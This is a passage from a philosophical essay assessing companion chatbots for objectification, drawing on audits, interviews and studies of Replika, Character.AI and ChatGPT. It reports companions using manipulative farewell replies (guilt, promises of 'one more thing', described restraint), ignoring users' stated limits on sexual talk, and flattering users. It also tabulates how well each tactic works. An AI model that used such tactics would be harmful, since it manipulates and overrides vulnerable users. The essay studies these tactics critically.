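An assessor also needs separate evidence for each feature, because one can be present without another. Papadaki imagines a slave owner who treats a slave as a mere tool but lets him make some decisions, and an employer who regards a cook as a mere tool but would never exchange him for another cook.

The second and third steps already cover instrumentality. It is present whenever a provider uses its users' attachment, and the third step is for judging how serious that is. The other nine features do not depend on the provider's purposes, so they can be present even when the provider uses nobody.

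### Denial of autonomy

People often say goodbye before they end a conversation with a companion chatbot, so an assessor can see whether the product respects their decision to leave. De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, and his co-authors tested this in 200 conversations with each of six companion apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

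The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, produced none. The study's headline rate of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

More recent accounts of the study give similar figures. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports nearly 40% for the five apps. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), a notice for a talk De Freitas was due to give in August, puts the rate at over one-third.

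Since nobody was really trying to leave, the audit cannot show how often actual users receive such replies. It used new accounts or fresh conversations, so it also provides little evidence about long relationships. But it shows how the apps behave by default, before they have much information about the user.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them on people. The last column of the table shows the average number of messages people sent after each kind of reply to their goodbye.

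| Tactic | What the companion's reply does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Claims to need the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer before the user goes | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Promises one more thing | 16% | 3.60 |
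| Restraint | Describes grabbing the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3% | Not tested |
| None (neutral goodbye) | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

More than 3,300 US adults took part in the experiments. In the one that produced the figures above, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a farewell and received one of the replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that the tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14-fold. The increase is so large because people who received a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic led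 to between three and four extra messages and kept people for 98 seconds instead of 16. That is a short time for one conversation, but an app could use the tactic every night.

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the chatbot promised one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, probably because people told the chatbot off and left. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt explained none of the effects, though people may feel little guilt towards a companion they met 15 minutes earlier. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Some pushed back, including one person who told a companion that had begged them to stay, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but many were polite.

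In a second experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A tactic that works so early doesn't need attachment, so the study is weak evidence that providers use attachment, the question at the second step, but much better evidence about autonomy.

A third experiment asked 1,137 people to imagine using an app that replied to a goodbye in one of these ways. On a 100-point scale, their readiness to give up the app averaged 74 after restraint and 70 after begging, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. After the promise of one more thing it was 43, which is not significantly different from neutral. The tactic that kept people longest therefore seems to carry the least risk of losing users. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing it. According to the HBS AI Institute notice, curiosity has less effect on people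 who perceive an intention to manipulate them. A provider that relies on this tactic therefore benefits when users don't notice it, so it can't defend the tactic by pointing out that they don't complain.

It is less clear that all of this denies people's autonomy. Users could close the app at any time, and a friend who says "Leaving already?" is not denying anyone's right to go home. An assessor should check whether the reply accepts the user's decision to leave, offers a reason to reconsider, or tries to get around it. "You asked me to remind you about your tablets" offers a reason that the user can weigh. Promising one more piece of news when there is none gets around the decision by making the user curious. Restraint and ignoring the farewell are worse, because they treat the decision as if it were not the user's. But those two tactics appeared in at most about 6% of replies from the five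 apps, and the most common tactic, premature exit, is often merely clingy. Denial of autonomy therefore partly fits these apps as a group.

Flourish's result undermines the excuse that a chatbot that talks about feelings will inevitably plead with users to stay. But one app cannot show that a wellness purpose makes the difference, and Chai, which openly trained its chatbot for engagement, had the lowest rate of the other five. De Freitas and his colleagues don't know whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or something else, or whether the designers know how common they are. An assessor can repeat the audit on a single product, send the provider the results and run it again some months later. If the product still tells people they may not leave, the provider can no longer say it didn't know.

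### Violability

A chatbot can't touch its users, so any boundaries it violates must be non-physical. Nussbaum already extends the idea of violation beyond the body. As she reads Marx, capitalists at least nominally protect workers' physical safety, but violate them spiritually by depriving them of control over the work through which they define themselves. That charge seems too strong for an app. A more modest one is that the app does things its users have said are off limits.

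Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had experienced this. A 20-year-old woman who used Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, said that her companion turned every topic sexual, even when she had asked it a question. She told it she didn't like this, and they argued, but it did not change. Another participant had been drawn to an app called Kindroid because it could make explicit images. Sexual content is therefore not a violation in itself. The Maoxiang user's complaint is that her companion continued after she refused.

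After a Character.AI user travelled to the city where her boyfriend lived, her companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else. Another user may have written the character to be jealous, as happened in a different case that Chen and Hiniker report, but the company has to supply the system that sends notifications. Such notifications are therefore better evidence about the company than the same words inside a conversation, especially if the user can't easily turn them off.

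In that other case, the companion that threatened suicide was based on a character with a mental illness, from a book its user did not know. It seemed like a gentleman at first, but later called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party. Someone who picks a possessive character on purpose has agreed to some possessiveness, but this user had not. The threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

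Assessors can check violability directly by telling the companion that a subject is off limits, then seeing whether it avoids that subject the next day, a month later and after an update. If it raises the subject again, they should look for a setting that enforces the limit. On present evidence, violability applies to some companions but not others, though interviews with 16 people cannot show how many products would fail this check.

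### Attention without respect

Denial of subjectivity is the hardest feature to apply, because a companion chatbot constantly asks what the user feels, while in Kant's account a lover absorbed in appetite stops asking what the other person feels. Chen and Hiniker call the chatbot's behavior hyper-attunement. One woman felt that her companion really cared about her because it would bring up small details she had mentioned days or even much longer before. A young man whose family did not understand his autism had a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have a family that hated it for that. He found this good for his mental health and thought the app was worth the $40 he paid.

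Companion chatbots take users' feelings into account in almost every message, but this may not rule out denial of subjectivity, because, as Nussbaum observes, a tool's purpose may require concern for its experiences. Slaveholders, she writes, may think with limited empathy about a slave's pleasure or pain. She also argues that *Playboy* allows women some subjectivity and autonomy because it is sexier to control a person than to own a thing. Papadaki writes that consumers of pornography want the women to like or dislike certain treatment, which requires the women to have feelings, so these men pay attention to women's feelings while still objectifying them.

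But Nussbaum's point also helps the provider. If someone can use a person as a tool without ignoring their feelings, a provider that studies people's moods to keep them as users might be guilty of instrumentality but not of denying subjectivity. This is the problem of attentive objectification, which means treating people as things while paying close attention to how they feel.

"Taking feelings into account" can mean using them as information or treating them as a reason to act in their own right. A dairy farmer who monitors his cows for stress because he believes that calm cows give more milk is using their stress as information. He treats it as a reason to act only if he would also try to relieve it when it had no effect on the milk. Nussbaum defines denial of subjectivity as treating someone's feelings as something that *need* not count, and the farmer may do this even if he watches his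 cows all day. Likewise, a provider denies its users' subjectivity if their feelings matter to it only as a way of predicting whether they will stay.

People who care for others for a living can pass this test, because mixed motives are fine as long as the other person's feelings have some weight of their own. A waiter may be attentive because he wants a tip, and few diners would feel objectified by that. But most waiters would also warn a departing customer that she had left her medicine on the table, even if she had already paid and they didn't expect to see her again. Similarly, attention meant to retain a user does not count as respect, but it is compatible with respect. To find out whether the user's feelings have weight of their own, an assessor has to find situations in which attending to them does not serve the provider's interests.

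Chen and Hiniker's study contains several conversations of this kind. A 19-year-old man told his Grok companion that he felt down, talked about it, and then said he felt better. If the aim was to make him feel better, the conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to tell it more and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. Another man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved, and he ended up asking about its worries. A Replika companion did somewhat better. When its user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, it encouraged her, but it also reminded her that she always had it.

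Even so, conversations give an assessor only limited evidence of how the provider treats users. A chatbot may ask an unnecessary question because people generally like chatbots that ask questions. The software also responds to each person's mood, while the managers who decide what to release may see only averages, so the chatbot's attention to a user doesn't show that the provider is attentive. The company's decisions are better evidence, particularly when they hurt users or when a gentler option would have cost money.

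### What happened when Replika changed

In February 2023, an update to Replika abruptly stopped its companions from taking part in erotic roleplay. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, writes that Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the update also affected adult subscribers in other countries. Voinea and colleagues connect the change with companions that had sexually harassed users. An earlier study by De Freitas, mentioned in the Harvard Gazette, found that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. If the share was similar in 2023, Replika's company, Luka, had good reason to expect that the update would distress users.

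Many users felt they had lost someone. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that the update made customers feel their companion no longer had the same identity, and that this feeling predicted mourning. In a newer study that Boles describes, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts about the Replika update and OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5 in August 2025. They compared the thirty days before each update with the thirty days after.

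| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The last row covers only posts that expressed loss, so it does not mean that a fifth of Replika users were in crisis. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably among its heaviest users, and the researchers classified the wording of posts without diagnosing the people who wrote them.

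Grief on this scale shows how attached people were, but not that Luka disregarded their feelings. Protecting children is a good reason to change a product, and it can outweigh users' feelings even when a company takes them into account. The suddenness is harder to excuse, because Luka could easily have warned adults and explained the change to them while still making it. In March 2023, the company restored the old version for people who had joined before February. Either it had eventually taken their feelings into account, or it was worried about losing angry subscribers.

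OpenAI's conduct can be read in the same two ways. It had announced GPT-5 in advance, but it cut off most users' access to GPT-4o, the warmer model that many preferred. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that the company restored the older model after protests and scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. Negative posts increased less than at Replika. Advance notice may have helped, but fewer people use ChatGPT for romance, which could also explain the difference.

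The end of a companion relationship may be the best place to check for denial of subjectivity, because a provider earns little from treating departing users well. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied online communities of people whose companions had changed or disappeared. They report that users receive no closure when an update, a safety measure or a shutdown ends a relationship, and that no platform has deliberately designed for such endings. Yet these products remember personal details while people use them, which suggests that providers attend to users' feelings mainly when doing so earns money. The neglect may have other causes, such as haste or lack of money, so denial of subjectivity fits only partly.

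If Luka gave too little thought to how removing the feature would affect people, it denied their subjectivity without treating them as tools, because it was not using anyone's attachment when it made the change. This is another reason to check each form of thing-like treatment separately.

### Fungibility and ownership

Marx's factory workers are a better guide to these two features than anyone in the pornography debate, because factory owners need their workers but don't desire them sexually. Nussbaum presents Marx's account without judging whether it is right. On that account, capitalists treat workers as interchangeable with other able-bodied workers, and at times with machines. They do not exactly own the workers, whose position is morally different from that of slaves. But they take the product of the workers' labour, the thing that is most the workers' own, and Nussbaum thinks this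 amounts to ownership in a very profound sense.

Providers treat users as interchangeable. If a new version of a chatbot drives away ten subscribers and attracts eleven similar ones, a live test will record an improvement. This is usually harmless, and a company with a million customers could hardly operate otherwise. Papadaki says that when she goes to the post office, she sees the employees as completely substitutable, because any of them can help her, and that there seems to be nothing wrong with this.

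Fungibility becomes serious when one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss. Suppose a new version of the chatbot amuses eleven thousand people and leaves ten so dependent on it that they stop seeing their friends. The average may still look excellent. Papadaki, following Kant, says that treating someone as easily replaceable gives them only relative value, when a person has dignity. An assessor should therefore ask whether the provider has set any limit on what may happen to an individual user, however well everyone else is doing. Nearly every provider treats users as fungible in the harmless sense, and those with no such limit also do so in the serious sense.

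Companions tend to promise users that they are irreplaceable. One companion in Chen and Hiniker's study told its user that she was the most important person in its life. A popular character could write the same thing to thousands of people in one evening. Users who found out might well feel replaceable, but their main complaint would be that the character had misled them.

Nobody literally owns a user, who can delete the app and download another. Marx's version of the ownership charge is more plausible because users make something. They choose a companion's personality, give it things to remember and spend months building a shared history. Some of this resembles work. The Maoxiang user said that every morning she told her companion she loved him, and he would ask again and again whether she meant it, so she kept swearing that she did. What users make is usually stored on the provider's servers,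 where the provider can alter it, as Luka did, or delete it.

A factory worker makes goods for someone else to sell, whereas a chatbot user enjoys the conversations herself. The company also supplied most of what she is fond of, and a record of someone's life isn't the person. MacKinnon wrote that sexuality is to feminism what work is to Marxism, because in each case what is most one's own has been taken away. The comparison doesn't extend easily to a user's capacity for love, because she keeps that capacity when she leaves, although she may lose her history with the chatbot.

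Ownership therefore applies only partly, at most. An assessor can find out how far by asking whether users can take their companion's character and memories to another service, and what would happen to that character and those memories if the company were sold. The charge would be much stronger against a failing provider that sold its companions to the highest bidder because it expected their attached users to come with them.

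### Features that mostly fail

Providers do not treat users as inert, because the business depends on what users do. Users have to write, choose, pay and come back, and a provider values them for this activity as a factory owner values workers for theirs. A reviewer of Papadaki's article suggested that slaveholders want slaves to be inert in a deeper sense, since they want no activity beyond the tasks they set. A provider might similarly prefer users who do nothing except chat. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it praised backing away as "a very smart thing to do". That could well make her less active outside the app, but the praise does not show that the provider regards her as incapable of acting, since chatbots flatter people about many things.

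Silencing fails for a similar reason, since the product constantly invites people to say more. What users say does sometimes have no effect, as when an app ignores a goodbye or a companion keeps talking about sex after the user objects. Denial of autonomy and violability already cover those cases, so including them under silencing would count the same fault twice. Silencing would fit a provider that trained its companion to change the subject whenever users criticised the company.

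Reduction to body and reduction to appearance hardly apply to users the provider never sees. Companion apps put great effort into the companions' bodies and faces, not the users'. Even the companion that told a woman her dress didn't look good was responding to her words. Both forms could apply to an app that asked users for photographs and treated them better or worse based on their looks.

### A scorecard

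The scorecard below shows a verdict on each feature for the companion apps in these studies as a group. It also covers Mira, the invented companion whose managers kept its frightened message because they knew it worked through users' attachment.

An assessor should not add up the verdicts. Sending sexual messages to someone who has asked the product to stop is worse than several mild faults together, and almost any large business would score a point for fungibility. "Unanswered" should not count as a pass, because it means nobody has looked.

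| Feature | What would show it | Apps in the studies | Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | Records showing that the provider relies on attachment to keep users or make them pay | Unanswered for most; behaviour alone cannot settle it | Fits |
| Denial of autonomy | Replies that ignore, forbid or get around a decision to leave | Fits partly; rates of manipulative farewells ranged from 0% to 59% | Fits partly; the message arrives as users decide whether to renew, but cancelling takes two taps |
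| Violability | The product crosses a limit after the user has stated it | Fits some companions; nobody knows how many | Unanswered |
| Denial of subjectivity | Users' feelings carry no weight once they stop affecting retention | Fits partly; the handling of updates and endings is the main evidence | Fits partly; the company measured renewals, and nothing shows that it asked how the message made people feel |
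| Fungibility | The provider accepts any loss to one user if the average improves | Fits in the harmless sense; the serious sense is unanswered | Fits in the harmless sense; everyone gets the same message |
| Ownership | Users cannot take away the character and history they helped to make, and the provider can sell them | Fits partly at most | Unanswered |
| Inertness | The provider treats users as unable to act | Fails | Fails |
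| Silencing | The product or provider prevents users from speaking or complaining | Mostly fails | Fails |
| Reduction to body | The provider treats users as no more than their bodies | Fails | Fails |
| Reduction to appearance | The provider treats users according to how they look | Fails | Fails |

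## Judging how users treat the chatbot and the people it imitates

Nussbaum writes that "treating things as objects is not objectification." Critics of companion chatbots often forget this when they say that a man objectified his AI girlfriend by insulting her, rewriting her personality and finally deleting her. If the software has no ends or experiences, he did not objectify it, however unpleasant his behaviour was.

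The user treated the chatbot as a tool, as his property and as replaceable, but people treat ballpoint pens that way too. Nussbaum remarks that denying autonomy and subjectivity would hardly be worth discussing for mere things, because they have no wishes to override. Gordon and Nyholm, in *Kantianism and the Problem of Child Sex Robots*, reach the same conclusion from Kant's distinction between persons and things. A robot without reason is a thing, so using it merely as a means violates no direct duty.

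If the man torments the chatbot while believing that it suffers, he is like someone who shoots at a scarecrow because he thinks it is a farmer. Each man's intention is appalling and shows a good deal about his character, but neither has harmed the victim he imagines.

The charge that users objectify a chatbot could succeed if the chatbot had interests. On Kant's account, it would also need to be rational, and a system that could suffer but not reason would be more like an animal. Feelings alone would be enough for a user to deny its subjectivity. A user who could reset such a partner at will might then objectify it, and the provider that sold it would bear more responsibility. Holdier and Weirich argue in *AI Romance and Misogyny* that consciousness alone would not make the relationship fair, because a romance app would still have to please its customer and could not leave. It would also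 be hard to identify the victim. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, since thousands of servers around the world generate the replies, as Isaac Shur explains in *Should Men Be Ashamed of Their AI Girlfriends?* (Blog of the APA, 2026).

### Whether treating a thing as a person demeans people

A user who does nothing wrong to the chatbot may still wrong real people. Some feminist philosophers have argued that personification, or treating a thing as a person, can itself objectify women. *Personification and Objectification* (Stear 2024) examines two arguments for this view. Stear attributes the first, which he calls the ontological argument, to Melinda Vadas, who was writing about pornography. The argument has five steps.

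1. Sexual desire is an appetite, like thirst. A picture of water cannot quench thirst, and a mere picture of a woman cannot satisfy sexual desire.
2. Pornography does satisfy it. So pornography is more than a picture, and men use it "as a woman", meaning in a woman's role, function or capacity.
3. Whatever people use as a woman is, in a formal sense, a woman.
4. The class of women therefore includes things that are not persons and cannot consent.
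5. Women as such are then not necessarily persons, and their consent becomes irrelevant to sex.

Langton supports the third step with an analogy. If something made of paper could do what a gun does, it would be a gun and not a picture of one. The argument extends easily to an AI girlfriend, which a company makes for people to use as a girlfriend.

Most of the steps are open to doubt. Saul, in *Tratar objetos como personas*, replies to the third step that a man who plays a woman's part in another man's sexual fantasy does not become a woman. Stear adds that belonging to the same class does not give two things the same moral standing. Humans and sponges are both animals, but we owe them different things. He also reports Papadaki's objection that the argument could equally raise the status of things, so that if pornography really were a woman, its users might need its consent.

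Stear's main objection is that making pornography cannot have caused the harm Vadas describes, even if nearly everything else in Vadas's argument is right. Suppose an object can become a woman when somebody uses it as one. According to Vadas, the harm is that women are then no longer *necessarily* persons. But what is necessary depends on what could happen, whether or not it ever does. If an object could become a woman, women were never necessarily persons, even before anyone made pornography. Similarly, Stear says, chocolate is not necessarily nice if somebody could make disgusting chocolate, even if nobody ever does.

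Koppelman (2013) thinks in *Another Solipsism* that Langton's more tentative version of the argument would condemn almost everyone. A person who notices an attractive stranger on a beach responds to an image and knows nothing about the stranger as a person. If desire for something that is not necessarily a person demeans real people, then so does this response. By the same reasoning, a widow who says good night to her husband's photograph would demean husbands.

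### What personification takes for granted

Saul, whose paper appeared in English as *On Treating Things as People* (2006), thinks there is a connection but that it runs the other way. Her example comes from Rachel Maines's history of the vibrator. According to Maines, doctors used to treat women for hysteria by massaging them to what we would now call orgasm. The treatment was lucrative but tiring, so doctors turned to machines, and in the early twentieth century women began buying machines to use at home. (Historians have since disputed this account, but Saul's argument needs only the example.)

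Saying that these women used a machine as a doctor does not sound insulting, because "doctor" names a job and the machine could do that part of it. "Woman" is not a job, so Saul thinks it makes sense to say that a man uses pornography as a woman only if he believes women have a defined role, which is to satisfy men. A man who believes that already treats women merely as means. Personification therefore presupposes a central part of objectification rather than producing it. Stear calls this the presupposition argument.

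An assessor cannot infer a user's view of women from the fact that he uses an app as a girlfriend. Stear's argument against this inference has two stages.

He first separates functions from capacities. A cocktail umbrella's function is to decorate drinks, so one that can't do that is a bad cocktail umbrella. It may also have the capacity to keep rain off a mouse, but failing at that doesn't make it a worse one. When a shop dresses a mannequin to show how a coat would look on a woman, it uses the mannequin to do something a woman has the capacity to do, but it doesn't imply that displaying coats is a woman's function. Likewise, a man who uses something to satisfy a desire that a woman could also satisfy need not believe that satisfying it is a woman's function.

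The argument's defenders could reply that using a thing "as a woman" means giving it the role that a sexist society assigns to women. Stear answers that people can recognise such a role without approving of it. A feminist might say that her washing machine does what men used to expect of wives, and be delighted that it does. She personifies the machine by describing the norm, without endorsing it. The defenders could add that typical users of pornography do endorse the norm. But that is what the defenders set out to prove, and if they already know it, they do not need the point about personification.

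### Whether a chatbot escapes these objections

A companion chatbot can do two things that a magazine cannot. It answers, and it lets users decide what it is like.

Because the software can converse, it is more natural to say that someone uses it as a girlfriend. This supports Vadas's third step but does not help her answer Stear's main objection, because talking artificial girlfriends were possible long before anyone built one.

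Customisation is a better reply to the distinction between functions and capacities. A user who sets his companion to "shy" and complains to customer service when it argues with him is holding it to a standard, because he thinks it has a function and is failing at it. But this is a standard for an app. People expect a chess program to play whenever they open it without expecting the same of their friends. The user demeans women only if he thinks they should meet the standard too. Some people may choose an obedient companion because they know they cannot ask a real person to be obedient.

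Stear's objections therefore hold for chatbots as well. Chatbots do provide more evidence of attitudes, because users write down what they want and often why. If a man tells his companion chatbot that all women should be like her, an assessor has found an objectifying belief. But the evidence is his statement, which would show the same belief if he had written it in a diary.

Stear suggests that philosophers should look instead at what a work invites people to imagine and whether it endorses what they imagine. A horror comedy invites its audience to enjoy violence without recommending it. An obedient AI girlfriend might similarly be a fantasy that users don't mistake for advice. This defence is weaker if the provider keeps telling users that the relationship is real.

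### What a romance app communicates

Holdier and Weirich think that romance apps endorse a view of women. They leave open whether a chatbot's replies count as speech, but argue that the system as a whole communicates something through its settings, its replies and the way it works. They compare it to a traffic light, which cannot speak but which a city can use to give drivers orders.

Holdier and Weirich argue that the message comes mainly from two features of every romance app. Users have "relational invulnerability", meaning that they never risk rejection, and the app's purpose is to keep them satisfied. Using terms from the philosopher J. L. Austin, Holdier and Weirich say that the apps perform two kinds of speech act. A verdictive settles how things stand, as when a referee calls a player offside, and romance apps do this by ranking women as something like background characters in a video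 game, who exist for the player's benefit. An exercitive changes what people are allowed to do, as when a parent sets a bedtime, and romance apps do this by permitting users to treat partners as made to order.

This account deals with the objection that a chatbot has no autonomy to deny. Holdier and Weirich are inclined to agree that it has none, but they think the problem is that the chatbot plays the part of a woman, and real women do have autonomy. They don't have to show that users go on to treat women worse. Similarly, a racist poster wrongs the people it caricatures even if nobody who sees it acts on it.

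Holdier and Weirich's argument requires the apps to have authority. A fan who shouts "offside" from the stands has not called anyone offside, because only the officials have the authority to do that. Holdier and Weirich suggest that romance apps might acquire authority through popularity, and mention Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that had more than 660 million users by 2020, though some used it for purposes other than romance. But popularity seems to be the wrong kind of authority. Millions of people play football video games, and the referees in those games cannot change the rules of football. Large technology companies might also lend the apps authority by promoting them.

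Finally, Holdier and Weirich suggest that users supply the authority by going along with what the app communicates. If someone at dinner remarks that the yams are burnt and nobody objects, everyone may then talk about the burnt yams. Similarly, a user who moves a slider from "shy" towards "flirty" accepts that he may set his partner's personality. But he might accept this only for a character in an app. Holdier and Weirich allow that if people generally treated these products as games, the products might no longer license anything.

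The case is much easier to make when a company states the message outright. The website for Orifice.AI, a sex toy with a built-in chatbot that was still in development in 2024, presented it as a replacement for "Modern Women". One can object to that without a theory of speech acts. An assessor should therefore read the provider's advertising before examining its sliders, and need not wait for research on users' behaviour to do so.

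### The dispute over AI girlfriends

Shur makes a similar charge against users, and thinks something is wrong with having an AI girlfriend even for men who "roleplay respectfully". A chatbot has no wellbeing, so a man need not ask what it wants or whether it consents. Some of these men have or could have relationships with women, yet choose a partner that cannot say no. Shur thinks this choice "signals a desire to treat women as objects", which makes the roleplay implicitly misogynistic even when it is not openly so.

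Shur's argument, like Saul's, moves too quickly from what a man wants from software to what he wants from women. Someone who would rather use a satnav than ask strangers for directions does not wish that strangers were machines. Shur may be right about many men, but he would need to know what they think of women, and he can't learn that just from the fact that they have a chatbot girlfriend.

Shur is more lenient towards women with AI boyfriends because they often report retreating from men who treated them badly. It is sensible to consider their motives, but men's motives should be considered too, and Shur himself says that lonely men deserve sympathy. If a person's motives matter this much, the roleplay is not misogynistic in itself, and an assessor cannot condemn a product just because men use it for romance.

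Women also use AI partners more than the phrase "AI girlfriend" suggests. Kuznetsova, in a commentary for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, reports that nearly one in three American men under 30 and one in four women under 30 have interacted with an AI romantic or sexual partner, although Holdier and Weirich describe the users of romance apps as mainly male. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in a relationship with Theodore, a customised version of the chatbot Claude. Vera says she had not set out to find a companion. When asked about itself, Theodore said it was "possessive, protective, devoted". This doesn't show that Vera thinks men in general should be possessive, so an AI partner's traits don't reveal what its user thinks a whole sex should be like.

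### Habits that carry over to people

Mistreating chatbots may also lead users to treat people worse. Kant made this argument about animals. He thought that a man who is cruel to a dog violates no duty to the dog but may grow cruel to people, so he has an indirect duty not to be cruel to it. Gordon and Nyholm note that the researcher Kate Darling has used the same reasoning to argue that social robots should have moral and legal protection.

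Gordon and Nyholm discuss how using humanlike machines might affect people in a much more disturbing case, sex robots that resemble children. Some fear that using such a robot would brutalise people, or that the resemblance would lead them to see real children as objects. Some philosophers hope instead that a robot would divert dangerous desires away from children. Gordon and Nyholm reply that only empirical studies could show which effect occurs, and conclude that a Kantian approach cannot settle the matter. If the argument from such effects is inconclusive there, it can hardly justify condemning a man who is rude to his companion chatbot. The same argument could also count in a user's favour, because someone who comforts a chatbot every evening might be practising kindness.

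Little direct evidence exists. Holdier and Weirich say no data yet show whether romance apps make users more misogynistic. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) cite research in which people who were more inclined to see machines as human also seemed more prone to dehumanise other people. Loneliness may partly explain this correlation, since Monti and her co-authors also cite findings that lonely people are more likely to see human qualities in machines.

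Holdier and Weirich doubt that research can easily isolate the effect, because the apps may attract men who already despise women. Researchers could reduce this problem by randomly assigning some volunteers a companion that always complies and others one that sometimes declines, then observing how each group handles disagreement with a real person some months later. A clear effect would show that a product was making users treat people worse, but not that they had objectified their chatbots.

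### Deference and self-control

Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, thinks that a deferential chatbot endangers the autonomy of the person giving it orders. Autonomy in Kant's sense is the ability to govern one's choices by reasons.

The argument draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied children playing marbles. Children who had a say in making the rules followed them better than younger children, who thought of rules as commands from above. Piaget concluded that people become autonomous only in relationships where each side has to give the other reasons. Rini infers that authority is bad for those who hold it. A parent who never has to explain a rule can act on any whim, and gradually loses practice at asking whether the whim makes sense. Users of chatbots face the same temptation, because a chatbot can talk like someone with reasons of its own but generally does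 what they ask.

The claim that chatbots defer to people has some support. *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse*, by Diverting Hate, cites a 2026 study in which leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. But nobody has shown that this weakens users' self-control. Piaget studied how children learn rules, and adults who have already learned to give reasons may not lose that ability by spending an hour a day with a chatbot. They also have colleagues and relatives who will argue with them. Rini's worry is most plausible for a user who has hardly anyone else to talk to.

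Companion chatbots do not always defer to their users. Rini discusses the Bing chatbot, which in 2023 told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose had first pressed it to reveal a hidden "shadow self", so Rini thinks he was in charge all along, like the client of a dominatrix. This explanation does not fit the Maoxiang user whose companion kept turning the conversation to sex after she had told it to stop. If anything, she was getting used to being ignored rather than learning to be a petty dictator.

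Rini's remedy is to treat mindless chatbots as if they were autonomous persons. That might be good practice for someone who gives an assistant curt orders, but it would be poor advice for a lonely user whose companion chatbot displays pleas not to log off, because she may already be giving its supposed feelings too much weight.

### Copies of real people

When a chatbot imitates a real person, that person can object. Holdier and Weirich discuss the actor Scarlett Johansson, who voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. She twice declined to let OpenAI use her voice, and the company later released a ChatGPT voice that, according to one analysis, sounded more like hers than 98% of other actors' voices did. OpenAI denied copying her deliberately and withdrew the voice. If it did copy her after she refused, it treated her voice as something it could take, which fits both denial of autonomy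 and ownership. This criticism would not apply if the resemblance was accidental.

Private copies raise the same question about users. Suppose Ines has told her former boyfriend not to upload her messages to a companion app, but he uploads 4,000 of them so that he can continue the relationship with a chatbot that writes like her.

He is probably not using Ines, since he acts only on a record of her, but he may still be treating her as a thing. He denies her autonomy by overriding her decision about who may be intimate with an imitation of her. Violability fits too, because he has crossed a limit she stated. Silencing fits at least partly, because the copy will agree in her style to things she has refused. All this is true even if Ines never finds out. Stear similarly argues that people can criticise reading someone's diary without permission whether or not it does any harm.

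The man may object that he could have imagined the same conversations, and that nobody needs permission to daydream. Koppelman also warns against condemning all fantasy. But unlike a daydream, the chatbot requires him to give Ines's private messages to a company, and it can keep producing words in her name afterwards. These differences are matters of degree, and a short story about her that he keeps in a drawer would fall somewhere between the daydream and the chatbot.

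Consent would change the verdict. If Ines were working abroad and the two of them had agreed to make copies of each other, he would be respecting her decision. But permission to build a copy that repeats her jokes does not cover sexual conversations with it, and that permission may end when the relationship does.

The provider may also objectify the person being imitated. If it advertises that users can "bring back your ex" and never asks whether the ex agreed, it has set up its business so that the ex's refusal makes no difference. An assessor can check this by trying to create a copy of a consenting colleague and seeing whether the app asks for any proof of permission. The colleague can then ask the company to remove the copy and note how long it takes.

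Copies of the dead are harder to judge. Monti and colleagues recount that Replika's history began with one, a chatbot that co-founder Eugenia Kuyda built from the text messages of a friend who had died. A dead person no longer sets ends, so it is unclear whether anyone can objectify them, and a copy made in grief may express care rather than indifference. But people set ends while they are alive that concern what happens after their death, as when a woman tells her family that she wants no chatbot made from her messages.

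## Comparing objectification with harm, manipulation and exploitation

People who dislike a companion chatbot are less likely to complain of objectification than to say that it hurts people (harm), plays on their feelings (manipulation), makes money out of loneliness (exploitation) or only pretends to be a friend (false friendship). Each of these charges needs different evidence, and a provider can easily answer an assessor who makes the wrong one.

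### Harm

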